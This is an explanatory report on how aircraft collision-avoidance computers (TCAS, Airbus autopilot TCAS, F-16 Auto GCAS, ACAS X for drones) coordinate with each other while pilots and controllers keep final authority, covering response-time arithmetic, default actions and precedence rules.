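# Coordination between autonomous machines when a human keeps the final say

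## The problem and the terms it needs

Coordination under human authority is the problem of getting two or more autonomous machines to act compatibly while a person keeps the final say. The problem arises wherever such machines move fast near one another, in the air, on roads and in war. It is hard mostly because computers can settle on a plan before a person can understand why they need one. Civil aviation has a long and unusually open record of dealing with this problem. Since 1990, airliners have carried computers that work out how to avoid a collision, and investigators have studied the failures closely.

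Two airliners are on crossing paths at the same altitude, each with a crew and a collision avoidance computer. A controller on the ground is responsible for keeping them apart, normally by three to five miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*), but that separation has failed. The computers exchange radio messages with each other over the machine-to-machine link. Each computer also displays and speaks its advice to its own crew, and the crew responds through the flight controls; this is the machine-to-human link. The controller talks to both crews by radio but is on neither link. The computers don't receive what the controller says, and the controller normally learns what they have advised only when a crew reports it.

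Two kinds of conflict can follow, and they need different solutions. Both computers may choose the same escape, such as a climb. Engineers can prevent this with a software rule that makes one computer change its choice. Or a computer may advise a climb while the controller orders a descent. Messages between the computers cannot resolve this second conflict, because the controller does not see them. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the computers on two aircraft had settled on opposite directions, but the aircraft collided after one crew obeyed the controller.

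The two conflicts also interact. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, warns in its booklet on the system that the advice works only if the other aircraft does not manoeuvre in a way that defeats it. A crew that uses its final say over its own aircraft therefore changes what is safe for the other aircraft, even if the other crew has done everything right.

The computers in this example are units of TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Once a second, a TCAS unit sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that answer radar with an identity and usually an altitude. It uses the replies to locate the other aircraft, projects the flight paths forward in straight lines and estimates the time until the closest approach. If that time gets short, the unit issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" and a yellow mark on the display, so that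 the crew can look for the other aircraft and prepare to respond. If the threat grows, the unit issues a resolution advisory some 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. This is an instruction such as "climb, climb", with a vertical speed to aim for. The direction of the instruction, up or down, is called its sense. TCAS never advises a turn, because its estimate of bearing is too rough to choose between left and right. TCAS is designed to advise the crew, who fly the aircraft themselves. Kuchar and Drumm trace this largely to what TCAS cannot detect: terrain, dangerous weather, aircraft without transponders, and the controller's instructions. TCAS also has no input that would show when two crews approaching parallel runways on a clear day are safely keeping apart by eye, so it may still issue an advisory. The pilots therefore have to weigh its advice against whatever else they know.

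### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation usually describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons this way. A human is in the loop if the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, on the loop if an operator can override the weapon as it does these things, and out of the loop if the weapon needs no human input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases, in order, to the Pentagon's terms semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous.

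The definitions refer to weapons, but they can be stated for machines in general. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts by itself and nobody can step in once it has started.

Airliners provide examples of the first two. Under the ordinary procedure, a pilot who gets a resolution advisory disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, so the avoidance doesn't begin until the pilot acts. Airbus has since built a mode in which the autopilot can fly the advisory. FlightGlobal, reporting the mode's European certification on the A380, wrote that if the autopilot is on, it flies the avoidance manoeuvre unless the pilot overrides it. *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014),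 by the international federation of airline pilots (IFALPA), calls for a warning before any automatic change of flight path and a way to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre.

The two arrangements differ in what happens if the crew does nothing. Under the ordinary procedure, the aircraft stays on the path that set off the alarm, whereas with the autopilot mode it carries out the advisory.

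The loop phrases mean little until one says which loop. An essay in the magazine Providence illustrates this with the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The fighter pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and computes its own course to the target. The human is out of the loop if it covers only the interception, but in the loop if it includes the decision to fire. The Congressional Research Service uses the wider loop and counts "fire and forget" missiles as in the loop because a person picked the target. That choice is defensible, but people in other trades make it differently. Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, notes that an engineer who hears of the "control" of an automated vehicle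 may picture sensors and actuators in a feedback loop, while a lawyer may picture a grant of authority like that from a principal to an agent.

The word "autonomous" has no settled meaning either. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the current official definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. This expressly includes weapons under an operator's supervision. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) had already noted that the earlier version of the Pentagon directive did the same. Human Rights Watch uses "fully autonomous" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for those whose supervision is too limited to count. The Pentagon would therefore call a weapon of this kind with an attentive supervisor autonomous,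 but Human Rights Watch would not call it fully autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people still routinely conflate such labels.

The phrase "in the loop" is ambiguous for TCAS, as it is for the missile. The crew is in the loop around the flight controls, but no human is in the loop where the two computers exchange messages to settle who climbs and who descends, because no crew member approves those messages. This report therefore uses "loop" only for the control of a single physical action by a single machine, such as a climb, a braking or a launch, and describes separately whatever the machines settle among themselves beforehand. In this sense, a human is in the loop when the AMRAAM is released, but not while it homes. When this report says that machines "choose" or "agree", it means the output of a procedure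 that people wrote. Wood (2026), who writes on the ethics of autonomous weapons, warns against reading real decisions into such language.

The Providence essay also argues, more fundamentally, that people who talk about loops start from the machine's task and fit the human around it, when they should define the human's task first and then ask where a machine can help. This seems right, and it is a reason to describe a person's position by what the person can do.

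### Final authority as three powers

Final authority over a machine consists of three powers, and a person can have one without the others. The power to approve means that nothing happens until the person consents. The power to stop lets the person halt an action that would otherwise go ahead. The power to replace lets the person substitute a different action. Smith's remark that to control can mean either to check or to commandeer seems to reflect a similar division. A person who can only check a machine has a veto, while one who can commandeer it decides what it does instead.

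A fighter pilot with a self-guiding missile has the power to approve but, if the missile has no link for calling it back, cannot stop or replace its action after launch. The supervisor of an on-the-loop weapon, as the Congressional Research Service describes the role, has the power to stop, and can monitor an engagement and halt it. This power does not include approving the engagement beforehand, and does not by itself let the supervisor redirect the weapon to another target. An Airbus crew using the autopilot mode does not have to approve the manoeuvre but can stop and replace it, since Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* lets the crew return to the manual procedure at any time. The crew of an airliner without the mode has all three powers over its own aircraft.

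Even the power to approve may not give a person the final say. Smith points out that a person and an automated system could each hold a veto over an attack, so the person's consent would be necessary but not sufficient. Lawmakers also choose among the powers, sometimes without saying so. Two treaties on road traffic require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Smith reports that under an amendment to one of them, drivers meet this requirement if they can "override" or "switch off" the systems that influence the driving. These are roughly the powers to replace and to stop, and the driver does not have to approve anything. A system that complies with international vehicle regulations does not even have to let the driver override it.

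Which person holds the power also matters. The FAA tells pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and it tells controllers not to contradict an advisory once a crew has reported responding to it. From that report until the manoeuvre ends, the pilot keeps all three powers over it and the controller has none. The FAA says that TCAS does not diminish the pilot's basic authority, and a crew may decline an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if the crew definitely has the other aircraft in sight and can stay clear of it. A crew that declines takes on responsibility for separation. The statement that "a human has the final say" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which human and which power.

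A human who formally has the final say may have little control in practice. Wood observes that an operator may have to press a button before a weapon fires and still not understand the situation or the machine well enough to have real control. It is hard to tell from the outside whether people are actually exercising their authority. In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft, Airbus found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of the situations with a resolution advisory, and it takes this as a sign of their confidence in the function. Airbus may well be right, but the figure would be the same if crews had too little time to form their own view and simply let the autopilot continue.

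### The order of the design

Anyone who sets up an arrangement of this kind has five jobs, and their order matters because each one constrains those after it.

The designer first has to measure the response window, which is the time a person has to understand a situation and answer before the answer no longer matters, and compare it with the time people actually take. TCAS allows a crew five seconds to begin a manoeuvre, and the assumption that crews can respond that quickly needs checking. If the window is too short for a considered answer, a power to approve will not work as its holder expects.

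The default action is what the machine does if the person doesn't answer in time. Every arrangement has one, even if its designers never chose one, because carrying on as before is also a default. That default is a bad one when two aircraft are on a collision course.

Defaults that look safe individually may not be safe together. For example, two aircraft that both climb whenever their crews are silent can still collide. The designer therefore has to give the machines a way to choose compatible actions without waiting for a person.

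A precedence rule sets in advance which of two conflicting instructions to follow. It has to cover the case in which a person contradicts a plan that both machines have already begun to carry out. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) presents the rule that puts TCAS above the controller as a decision that the International Civil Aviation Organization and national authorities took in response to the Überlingen accident.

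Testing is the last step, and it has to include the people. When Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory simulated TCAS encounters, it included pilots who responded exactly as assumed in the software's design, as well as pilots who were slow, overreacted, flew the wrong way or did nothing.

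## How long the human has, and what happens if no answer comes

A person's response window is the warning time minus the time the manoeuvre needs, minus any delay on the link between the person and the machine:

W = T(warning) − T(manoeuvre) − T(link)

The warning time runs from the alert to the predicted collision. The manoeuvre time runs from the first movement of the controls until the machine has gained the separation it needs. The link delay is the time the alert takes to reach the person plus the time the answer takes to come back. This delay is practically zero for a crew in the cockpit, but it may not be for a pilot at a ground station.

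An airliner's collision avoidance system issues a traffic advisory 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before it, according to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024). The times are longer at higher altitudes. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, they are 40 seconds for a traffic advisory and 25 seconds for a resolution advisory.

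Suppose two airliners in this band are flying level at the same height on a collision course, and only one manoeuvres. TCAS predicts the result of its advice by assuming a standard manoeuvre, which Kuchar and Drumm describe as a 5-second pause for the crew to respond, an acceleration of 0.25 g, and then a steady climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute. In their worked example, the aircraft must pass at least 400 feet apart vertically.

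A climb of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, and 0.25 g is about 8 feet per second squared, so the aircraft takes about 3.1 seconds to reach its climbing speed. In that time it gains about 39 feet less than it would have gained at full speed. If the crew starts d seconds after the advisory, the separation at the closest approach is therefore

separation = 25 × (25 − d) − 39 feet

A crew that starts the manoeuvre 5 seconds after the advisory gets about 460 feet. A crew that starts after 10 seconds gets about 335 feet, which is less than the 400 feet needed. Reaching 400 feet takes about 17.6 of the 25 seconds, so the crew has about 7.4 seconds to start. That is only 2.4 seconds more than the response time assumed in TCAS.

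The crew gains another second for every 25 feet of height difference at the start, if the difference is in the right direction. A stronger manoeuvre also gives the crew more time. At 2,500 feet per minute, the rate used for the TCAS "increase climb" announcement, the aircraft needs only about 12.2 seconds, which leaves the crew almost 13. TCAS starts with a lower rate because, as Kuchar and Drumm explain, it selects the smallest change of vertical speed that gives the required separation. The crew therefore has less time to think, but the gentler manoeuvre disturbs other traffic less.

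If the other aircraft moves the opposite way at the same moment and rate, each has to move only 200 feet, and the window grows to about 15.4 seconds. But each crew's window then depends on how promptly the other crew responds, and TCAS does not rely on that response when it chooses between up and down.

At low altitude, the time left for the crew to respond can be negative. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, the resolution advisory comes only 15 seconds before the closest approach. If the aim were still 400 feet of vertical separation and both aircraft were at exactly the same height, a single aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute could not reach it even if the crew reacted instantly. If both aircraft maneuvered, the crews would have about 5.4 seconds to respond. Exactly equal heights are the worst case, and a designer who relies on a human answer has to know when such cases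 occur.

The traffic advisory makes the 5-second assumption more reasonable because it puts the crew on alert before they have to respond. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, it comes 15 seconds before the resolution advisory. The crew cannot use those 15 seconds to approve a manoeuvre, because TCAS has not selected one yet. The pilots' federation IFALPA notes that pilots have only 2.5 seconds to respond if TCAS later strengthens or reverses the resolution advisory, which makes sense only for a crew already flying the first manoeuvre.

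The warning time is a prediction. TCAS's estimates may lag behind the real situation when an aircraft suddenly accelerates, partly because TCAS filters the data. If the other aircraft levels off or dives late, the crew may get much less than 25 seconds.

### How fast people take over

Most of the controlled research on how quickly people take over from automation concerns car drivers. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the participant does something else. The car then issues a takeover request, and the researchers time the driver's return to manual control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review of this literature, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, and that these means averaged 2.72 seconds. The review attributes the variation to differences between drivers, what they were doing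 when the request came, and the traffic situation and its urgency. In a set of 1,143 takeovers cited in the review, the mean ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across four vehicle manufacturers. Times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, according to the review.

An experiment at Delft University of Technology shows how researchers produce such numbers. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants sat in a fixed-base simulator and worked on a memory task while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. The simulator issued a takeover request when the car was 7 seconds, or about 190 metres, from a collision scene. Each participant did nine takeovers, one for every combination of three traffic densities and three side tasks. By the formula above, the driver's window is shorter than 7 seconds because braking or changing lanes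 takes part of that time.

The request to take over came nine times, always between 30 and 60 seconds after the car began to drive itself. The experimenters varied the timing within that range so that participants could not predict it exactly. Participants in such an experiment presumably expect to take over, unlike a driver whose car has managed without help for two hours, so times measured this way are probably shorter than in real use.

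Takeover times can also vary widely within a single study. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which studies drivers on real roads, cites a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Most drivers were fairly quick and a few were very slow, and Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution rather than a single typical value. The 2026 paper also cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, which measured how much takeover time changes with the time available, side tasks, and the form and urgency of the request. It cites earlier work showing that speed alone is a poor measure of a safe takeover, since a driver can have both hands on the wheel without yet understanding what is ahead.

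These times do not apply directly to cockpits. Airline pilots train for advisories, usually get a traffic advisory first, and receive an instruction that names the manoeuvre, whereas a driver has to work out what to do. Pilots' response times probably have a similar distribution, though, with many quick answers and a few very slow ones.

Slow answers matter most because a manoeuvre fails when the person takes longer than the window W, and the mean response time is a poor guide to how often that happens. For example, two hypothetical groups of pilots might each have a window of 7.4 seconds and a mean response time of 3 seconds. In the first group, everyone responds in exactly 3 seconds and never misses the window. In the second, 95% of responses take 2 seconds and 5% take 22 seconds, so one in twenty misses it. Training that cut the second group's quick responses from 2 seconds to 1 would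 lower its mean by almost a third without preventing any failures.

If a plan for two aircraft works only when both crews respond in time, and each crew is independently late 5% of the time, the plan fails almost 10% of the time. A designer therefore needs to know what share of people answer within W, measured under conditions like those of real use. Unless that share is 100%, the machine will sometimes act without an answer.

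### Three ways to treat silence

A machine can wait for approval and do nothing if no answer comes. It can announce what it is about to do, wait out the response window and go ahead if nobody objects. Or it can act at once and let the person override it. In the terms used so far, a human is in the loop in the first design and on the loop in the other two.

The choice between the first two depends on the costs of two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, M the cost of missing a real threat, and F the cost of acting on a false one. Let q be the probability that the person answers in time, and assume for the moment that a timely answer is always correct. Then only silence causes losses, and the expected losses are

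approval design: (1 − q) × p × M

act unless stopped: (1 − q) × (1 − p) × F

Both contain the factor (1 − q), which therefore cancels when one compares them. Acting on silence is the better default when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

With invented numbers, let p be 0.95 and M be 1, so that harm is measured in missed threats. If a false action is 10 times as bad as a miss, the left side is 0.95 and the right side is 0.5, so the machine should act if no answer comes. If a false action is 100 times as bad, the right side is 5, and the machine should wait for approval even though the threat is real 19 times out of 20. The two defaults are equally good when a false action is 19 times as bad as a miss.

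| Cost of a false action | Chance of a timely answer | Loss if silence means no action | Loss if silence means action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 misses | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| 10 misses | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| 100 misses | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| 100 misses | 0.5 | 0.475 | 2.5 |

A less punctual person raises the losses of both designs in proportion but does not change which is better. A designer who cannot measure q well can therefore still choose the right default, and needs q only to learn how much the choice matters.

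In collision avoidance, by contrast, an unnecessary climb usually does far less harm than a collision. If it does a thousandth as much harm, the system should act without an answer whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds about one in a thousand. But this calculation leaves out the later effects of nuisance alerts. Kuchar and Drumm warn that false alarms may lead pilots to lose trust in TCAS and ignore it. F should therefore include the harm from later warnings that a crew will disregard.

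The second design waits for a veto before acting, while the third acts at once and lets a person cut the action short. In the TCAS example, a 5-second wait loses 125 feet of separation. Acting at once avoids that loss, but the machine begins every false action, including those an attentive person would have vetoed. Let D be the harm from the delay, and f the harm from a false action that a person cuts short. Acting at once is better when p × D exceeds (1 − p) × q × f. This condition is easier to meet if the machine can begin gently and undo what it has started, as an autopilot can with a climb, and much harder to meet if nobody can call the action back, as with a missile in flight.

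The lack of an answer can also be evidence about the threat. The simple comparison assumes that people are equally likely to answer whether or not the threat is real. If they are not, p should be the probability that the threat is real given that nobody answered. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fighter is diving steeply and there is a 20% chance that its pilot is unconscious. An unconscious pilot never pulls up, while a conscious one pulls up in time in 99% of cases. If the last moment for pulling up passes and the pilot has not done so, the probability that the pilot is unconscious rises from 20% to about 96%, and the case for acting goes from doubtful to strong.

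Over-trust, which researchers often call automation bias, means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. It breaks the result in a different way, by affecting the two designs unequally. Under approval, the person has to act before anything happens, whereas under a veto, doing nothing looks the same as agreeing. The chance of a timely answer may therefore differ between the designs, in which case it no longer cancels.

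Acting on silence was better in the earlier case where a false action is as bad as 10 misses, but the ranking reverses if too few people check proposals that will go ahead anyway. If 90% of people answer in time when the machine needs their approval, but only 50% consider the proposal in time when it doesn't, the approval design loses 0.095 and the veto design loses 0.25. The veto design is better only if at least 81% of people still consider the proposal in time.

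Over-trust can also make approval fail. Suppose the same 90% still answer in time, but all of them say yes without looking. The approval design now carries out every false action that gets a timely yes, and it still misses every real threat for which the answer comes too late. Its expected loss is 0.545, compared with 0.5 for a machine that acts with no human involved. A person who approves everything is therefore slightly worse than no person, even though a log showing prompt answers in 90% of cases would look excellent.

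### The Airbus autopilot that flies the advisory

Airbus' AP/FD TCAS (autopilot/flight director TCAS) function flies TCAS advisories immediately, and the crew can override it. A warning, called a traffic advisory, usually comes first. When TCAS issues one, the function arms itself and shows this on the flight display. Under Airbus' procedure, the pilot flying announces "TCAS blue", makes sure that the automatic throttle is on, and prepares for a possible manoeuvre. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS permits. Once the aircraft is clear of the conflict, the autopilot returns at 1,000 feet per minute towards the altitude the crew had selected.

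The crew can take over in two ways. A pilot can fly the manoeuvre by hand using the flight director, guidance bars on the display that show how to move the controls. Or the pilot can go back to the standard procedure by switching off the autopilot and the guidance bars and following the green band on the vertical speed scale.

The main argument for the function is that it prevents late responses. An unsigned reference page, *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, says that the automatic manoeuvre starts within 3 to 5 seconds and accelerates at 0.15 to 0.25 g. In the 25-second example above, those figures would produce between about 435 and 510 feet of separation. A crew that starts on time gets 460 feet, so the autopilot has no great advantage over a good crew, but it has a large one over a crew that starts after 10 seconds or moves the wrong way. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses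 to ACAS RAs*, a requirements document from the European air traffic research programme to which Airbus contributed, says the reason for connecting TCAS to the autopilot is that pilots' responses often do not exactly match those TCAS is designed for, which reduces the safety benefit.

The objections are partly about principle. A Boeing spokesperson told Aviation Today (2018) that the company's philosophy was for the pilot to remain in full control during manoeuvres to avoid traffic or terrain. That view is defensible, since a crew that flies the manoeuvre itself may be quicker to notice a danger that TCAS cannot detect. But it leaves no fallback if the crew is not paying attention or does not respond in time.

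In practice, the default depends on whether the autopilot is on. If it is off, the guidance bars still show the crew what to do, but the aircraft does not take avoiding action by itself. Crews also have to stay practised in both procedures, because the automatic function may be missing or broken. Airbus reported in 2021 that the function was active on only slightly more than 30% of the A320-family and A330 aircraft in service, although it was standard on every A350 and A380. Two airliners that meet may therefore have opposite defaults, and neither crew knows which applies to the other aircraft.

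IFALPA accepts automatic responses on two conditions. Designers should disable them below 1,500 feet above the ground, so that nuisance alerts do not trigger manoeuvres during take-off and landing, and the manoeuvre should put as little load as possible on people in the cabin. Both conditions reduce the harm from false alerts, but the first removes the automatic response at heights where, by the arithmetic above, a crew acting alone has the least time.

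### Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighters

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so in 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last moment when this can still prevent a collision.

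The system is cleverly designed to start late. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who worked on it, told Aviation Today that tests had put the last point at which an alert pilot could still prevent a crash at 1.5 seconds. If the pilot has not reacted by then, the system takes over. It can wait that long because it reacts faster than a person and can pull up very hard. An airliner that climbs at 25 feet per second cannot pull up as hard, so an automatic response has to begin while the crew could still act.

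Waiting so long also keeps false actions rare. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an effort to build open-source versions, lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and avoid the ground. If the software cannot verify its attitude sensors, it switches itself off rather than risk pulling the aircraft the wrong way. Non-interference ranks above avoiding the ground because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected.

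According to *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, a hazard note by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, the test team on an experimental F-16 at first let the pilot override the collision avoidance system at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. In tests close to the terrain, overriding in the wrong direction for only 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet. The team concluded that full override authority reduced protection, so it locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the recovery but let the pilot pull harder. The pilot can still turn the system off with a switch at the base of the stick or by pushing on the stick with 19 pounds of force.

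The pilot can therefore still stop the recovery but is much less able to replace it. This seems sensible, because the recovery leaves no room for partial corrections. It also shows that "the pilot can override it" may describe very different arrangements. A later design study, *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025), still requires that the pilot be able to intervene. It lists this under "do no harm", along with not injuring the pilot, damaging the aircraft or putting it into uncontrollable flight.

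Fighter Sweep, a site about military flying, has a second-by-second account of one recovery. An instructor in another aircraft saw a student diving and radioed "2 recover!" as the student passed 12,320 feet at 587 knots. Two seconds later the student was at 10,800 feet in a 55-degree dive, and the instructor called again. Less than two seconds after that, during the third call, the system pulled the aircraft up from 8,760 feet at 652 knots. The instructor had understood the danger in time but could not move the student's controls, and the student, who alone had authority over the aircraft, could not use it.

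The system has a good record of saves, but the counts come from its developers. In 2018 Aviation Today reported that it had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the air force and NASA, now claims 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, on a page that still describes the system's June 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a plan. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reports that Israel will fit the system to its F-16s, quotes the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch as saying it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. It is hard to tell whether the saves have stopped or the company has stopped updating the count.

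A count of saves also leaves out how often the system pulled up for no reason and whether it ever harmed a pilot. The FAA VAIL project states that no F-16 accidentally flew into the ground in the more than eight years after the system was installed. This is stronger evidence than a count of saves, because such crashes had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, by Lockheed Martin's figures. The Air Force Research Laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths is best read as a projection.

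Other air forces evidently find the case for Auto GCAS convincing. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the navy will begin fitting it to two types of jet. In Taiwan, an F-16V vanished over the sea in January 2026 after its pilot reported a software anomaly and showed signs of disorientation. *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026) reports that two days later the defence minister promised that all the F-16Vs would have the system by the following year; 139 of them lacked it. The cause of the loss was still unknown, so one cannot conclude that the system would have saved this pilot.

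Whether airliners should have it is less settled. Flynn thought the engineering would be easy. A source at Airbus told Aviation Today that limitations add complexity, and Boeing's spokesperson saw no customer interest and no economic or safety benefit to offset the cost of certification and retraining. According to the FAA VAIL project, large transport aircraft, unlike fighters, climb too poorly to rely on a single pull-up, so the software has to choose among at least three manoeuvres: straight ahead, left and right. Airline pilots are also much less likely than fighter pilots to faint in a turn. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence that the crew needs rescuing, so the argument that works well for fighters is weaker for airliners.

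### Unmanned aircraft and the lost link

The last term of the formula matters when an aircraft has no pilot on board. In the 25-second example, the crew had 2.4 seconds to spare beyond the 5 seconds TCAS allows. If the link takes more than 2.4 seconds to carry the alert to the remote pilot and the command back, it uses up that margin, even if the remote pilot responds as quickly as a crew in a cockpit.

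The manoeuvre may take longer as well. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the versions of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, called ACAS Xu, ACAS sXu and ACAS Xr. Many of these aircraft manoeuvre less well than airliners, so these versions advise lower vertical speeds and compensate by also advising turns, sometimes together with a climb or descent. A hypothetical aircraft that can climb at only 500 feet per minute would need about 48 seconds to gain 400 feet, so 25 seconds of warning would be too little, whoever gave the order.

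ACAS X selects the manoeuvre, but whether the aircraft flies it without waiting for the remote pilot depends on how ACAS X is connected to the flight controls. The case for an automatic response is strong where the link delay plus a slow pilot response would exceed the time available. A sudden manoeuvre also can't injure passengers, because there are none on board. However, the remote pilot may know about things the sensors miss, such as a closed area or an agreement with the controller, and a mistaken manoeuvre can still endanger people in other aircraft.

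The remote pilot's command to override an automatic response travels over the same link, so it arrives late too. Kuchar and Drumm point out that when only a few seconds remain, delays in the response of pilot and aircraft can cause a change of direction to take effect at the wrong time and reduce the separation further. A remote pilot who sees the aircraft turning left and orders it to the right is responding to a situation that is already some seconds old. The aircraft could reasonably reject replacement commands during the last part of a manoeuvre, much as the fighter system locks out roll and yaw, but still accept a command to stop.

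If the link fails altogether, the remote pilot cannot approve or override anything. Unmanned aircraft commonly have a lost-link procedure, which is a route the operator loads beforehand, for example back to base or to a holding area. The procedure does not by itself avoid traffic on the way. If collision avoidance needs approval, an aircraft that has lost its link will not act on any advisory and will continue along its route. If the response is automatic, the aircraft will still avoid a collision, but no one can override it, so a machine designed for a human on the loop is operating with the human out of the loop.

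The automatic response should be one that its designers would accept without human supervision, because it will eventually have to run without any. It should also not depend on detecting that the link is down. An aircraft usually detects a lost link when an expected signal fails to arrive. If it waits 10 seconds for that signal but has only 7.4 seconds to respond, it will start too late. It is safer for the aircraft to respond in the same way whether or not the link works, and to treat any command from the remote pilot as a correction.

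After avoiding traffic, the aircraft also has to return to its course. The NASA report *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)* (Scheff, 2018) reviews requirements for doing both automatically. The two need to be considered together when the link is down, because an aircraft that turns back too early may fly into the traffic it has just avoided.

An unmanned aircraft that loses the command link to its pilot on the ground may still be able to coordinate with an approaching airliner on which of them climbs and which descends. Its transponder uses a separate radio channel from the command link.

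## How machines agree on compatible actions

Two collision avoidance computers settle which aircraft climbs and which descends by exchanging restrictions. Each sends a single restriction on the direction the other may choose, without sending its full plan. The restriction travels over the Mode S data link, the radio channel that the transponders already use to report identity and altitude.

### The TCAS exchange step by step

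TCAS first detects a threat. It estimates the time left until the closest approach, called tau, by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. For two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, tau is 25 seconds. TCAS declares the other aircraft a threat if tau is below the limit for that altitude and the two aircraft are, or soon will be, close in altitude. The FAA explains that Version 7.0 of TCAS added a filter to reduce advisories against aircraft that will pass at a safe horizontal distance.

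TCAS next chooses the sense, which is the direction of the maneuver, up or down. It checks whether the other aircraft has already sent a restriction and, if so, normally selects the direction still allowed. If there is no restriction, TCAS chooses from the geometry alone, as it would against an aircraft without TCAS. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent and compares the vertical separation each would produce. It chooses the direction that avoids passing through the other aircraft's altitude if that gives the required separation, even when crossing would give more.

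TCAS then selects the strength of the advisory, normally the weakest that still gives the required separation. Versions before 7.1 could issue the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant reducing the climb or descent to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute, but some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. Version 7.1 replaces it with an instruction to level off, which is a larger change than the separation requires but harder to misunderstand.

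The message expresses the sender's choice as a restriction on the receiver. An aircraft that intends to pass above the other sends "do not pass above". This wording comes from the international standard, which the Civil Aviation Authority of Bangladesh's *ANO10 Volume IV* (2024) reproduces. The message doesn't specify a vertical speed, so the receiving computer works out its own.

The standard also covers lost and damaged messages. The sender repeats the message until it gets a reply, up to a limit of 6 to 12 attempts spread over a tenth of a second. If no reply comes, it continues its normal processing and tries again in the next one-second cycle. The receiver rejects any message that fails a parity check, a simple test for bits damaged in transmission. It keeps a valid restriction until the sender cancels it or 6 seconds pass without a renewal.

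In most encounters, one computer declares the threat slightly before the other, so its restriction arrives before the second computer has to choose. This is leader-follower coordination, in which one machine chooses first and tells the other which choices are ruled out. If both computers declare the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction, they compare their Mode S addresses, the unique 24-bit numbers that identify the transponders. The aircraft with the lower address keeps its choice and the other reverses. Katz and colleagues simplify this by calling the lower-address aircraft the leader, but in the FAA's fuller account, the first aircraft to detect the threat usually leads.

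The computer with the lower address may also disregard a restriction that arrived no more than three cycles ago if the other aircraft's choice would make the two aircraft cross altitudes. It may likewise disregard a restriction if complying would be more likely to reduce the separation than to increase it. In both cases, the computer with the higher address has to adapt.

Comparing addresses works because both computers already have both addresses from ordinary surveillance and will always identify the same one as lower. The address has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to climb, and a rule that sent the better climber up might produce better manoeuvres. But the computers would need identical performance data to apply that rule. If their data differed slightly, each could select a climb for its own aircraft.

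### Two aircraft that both choose to climb

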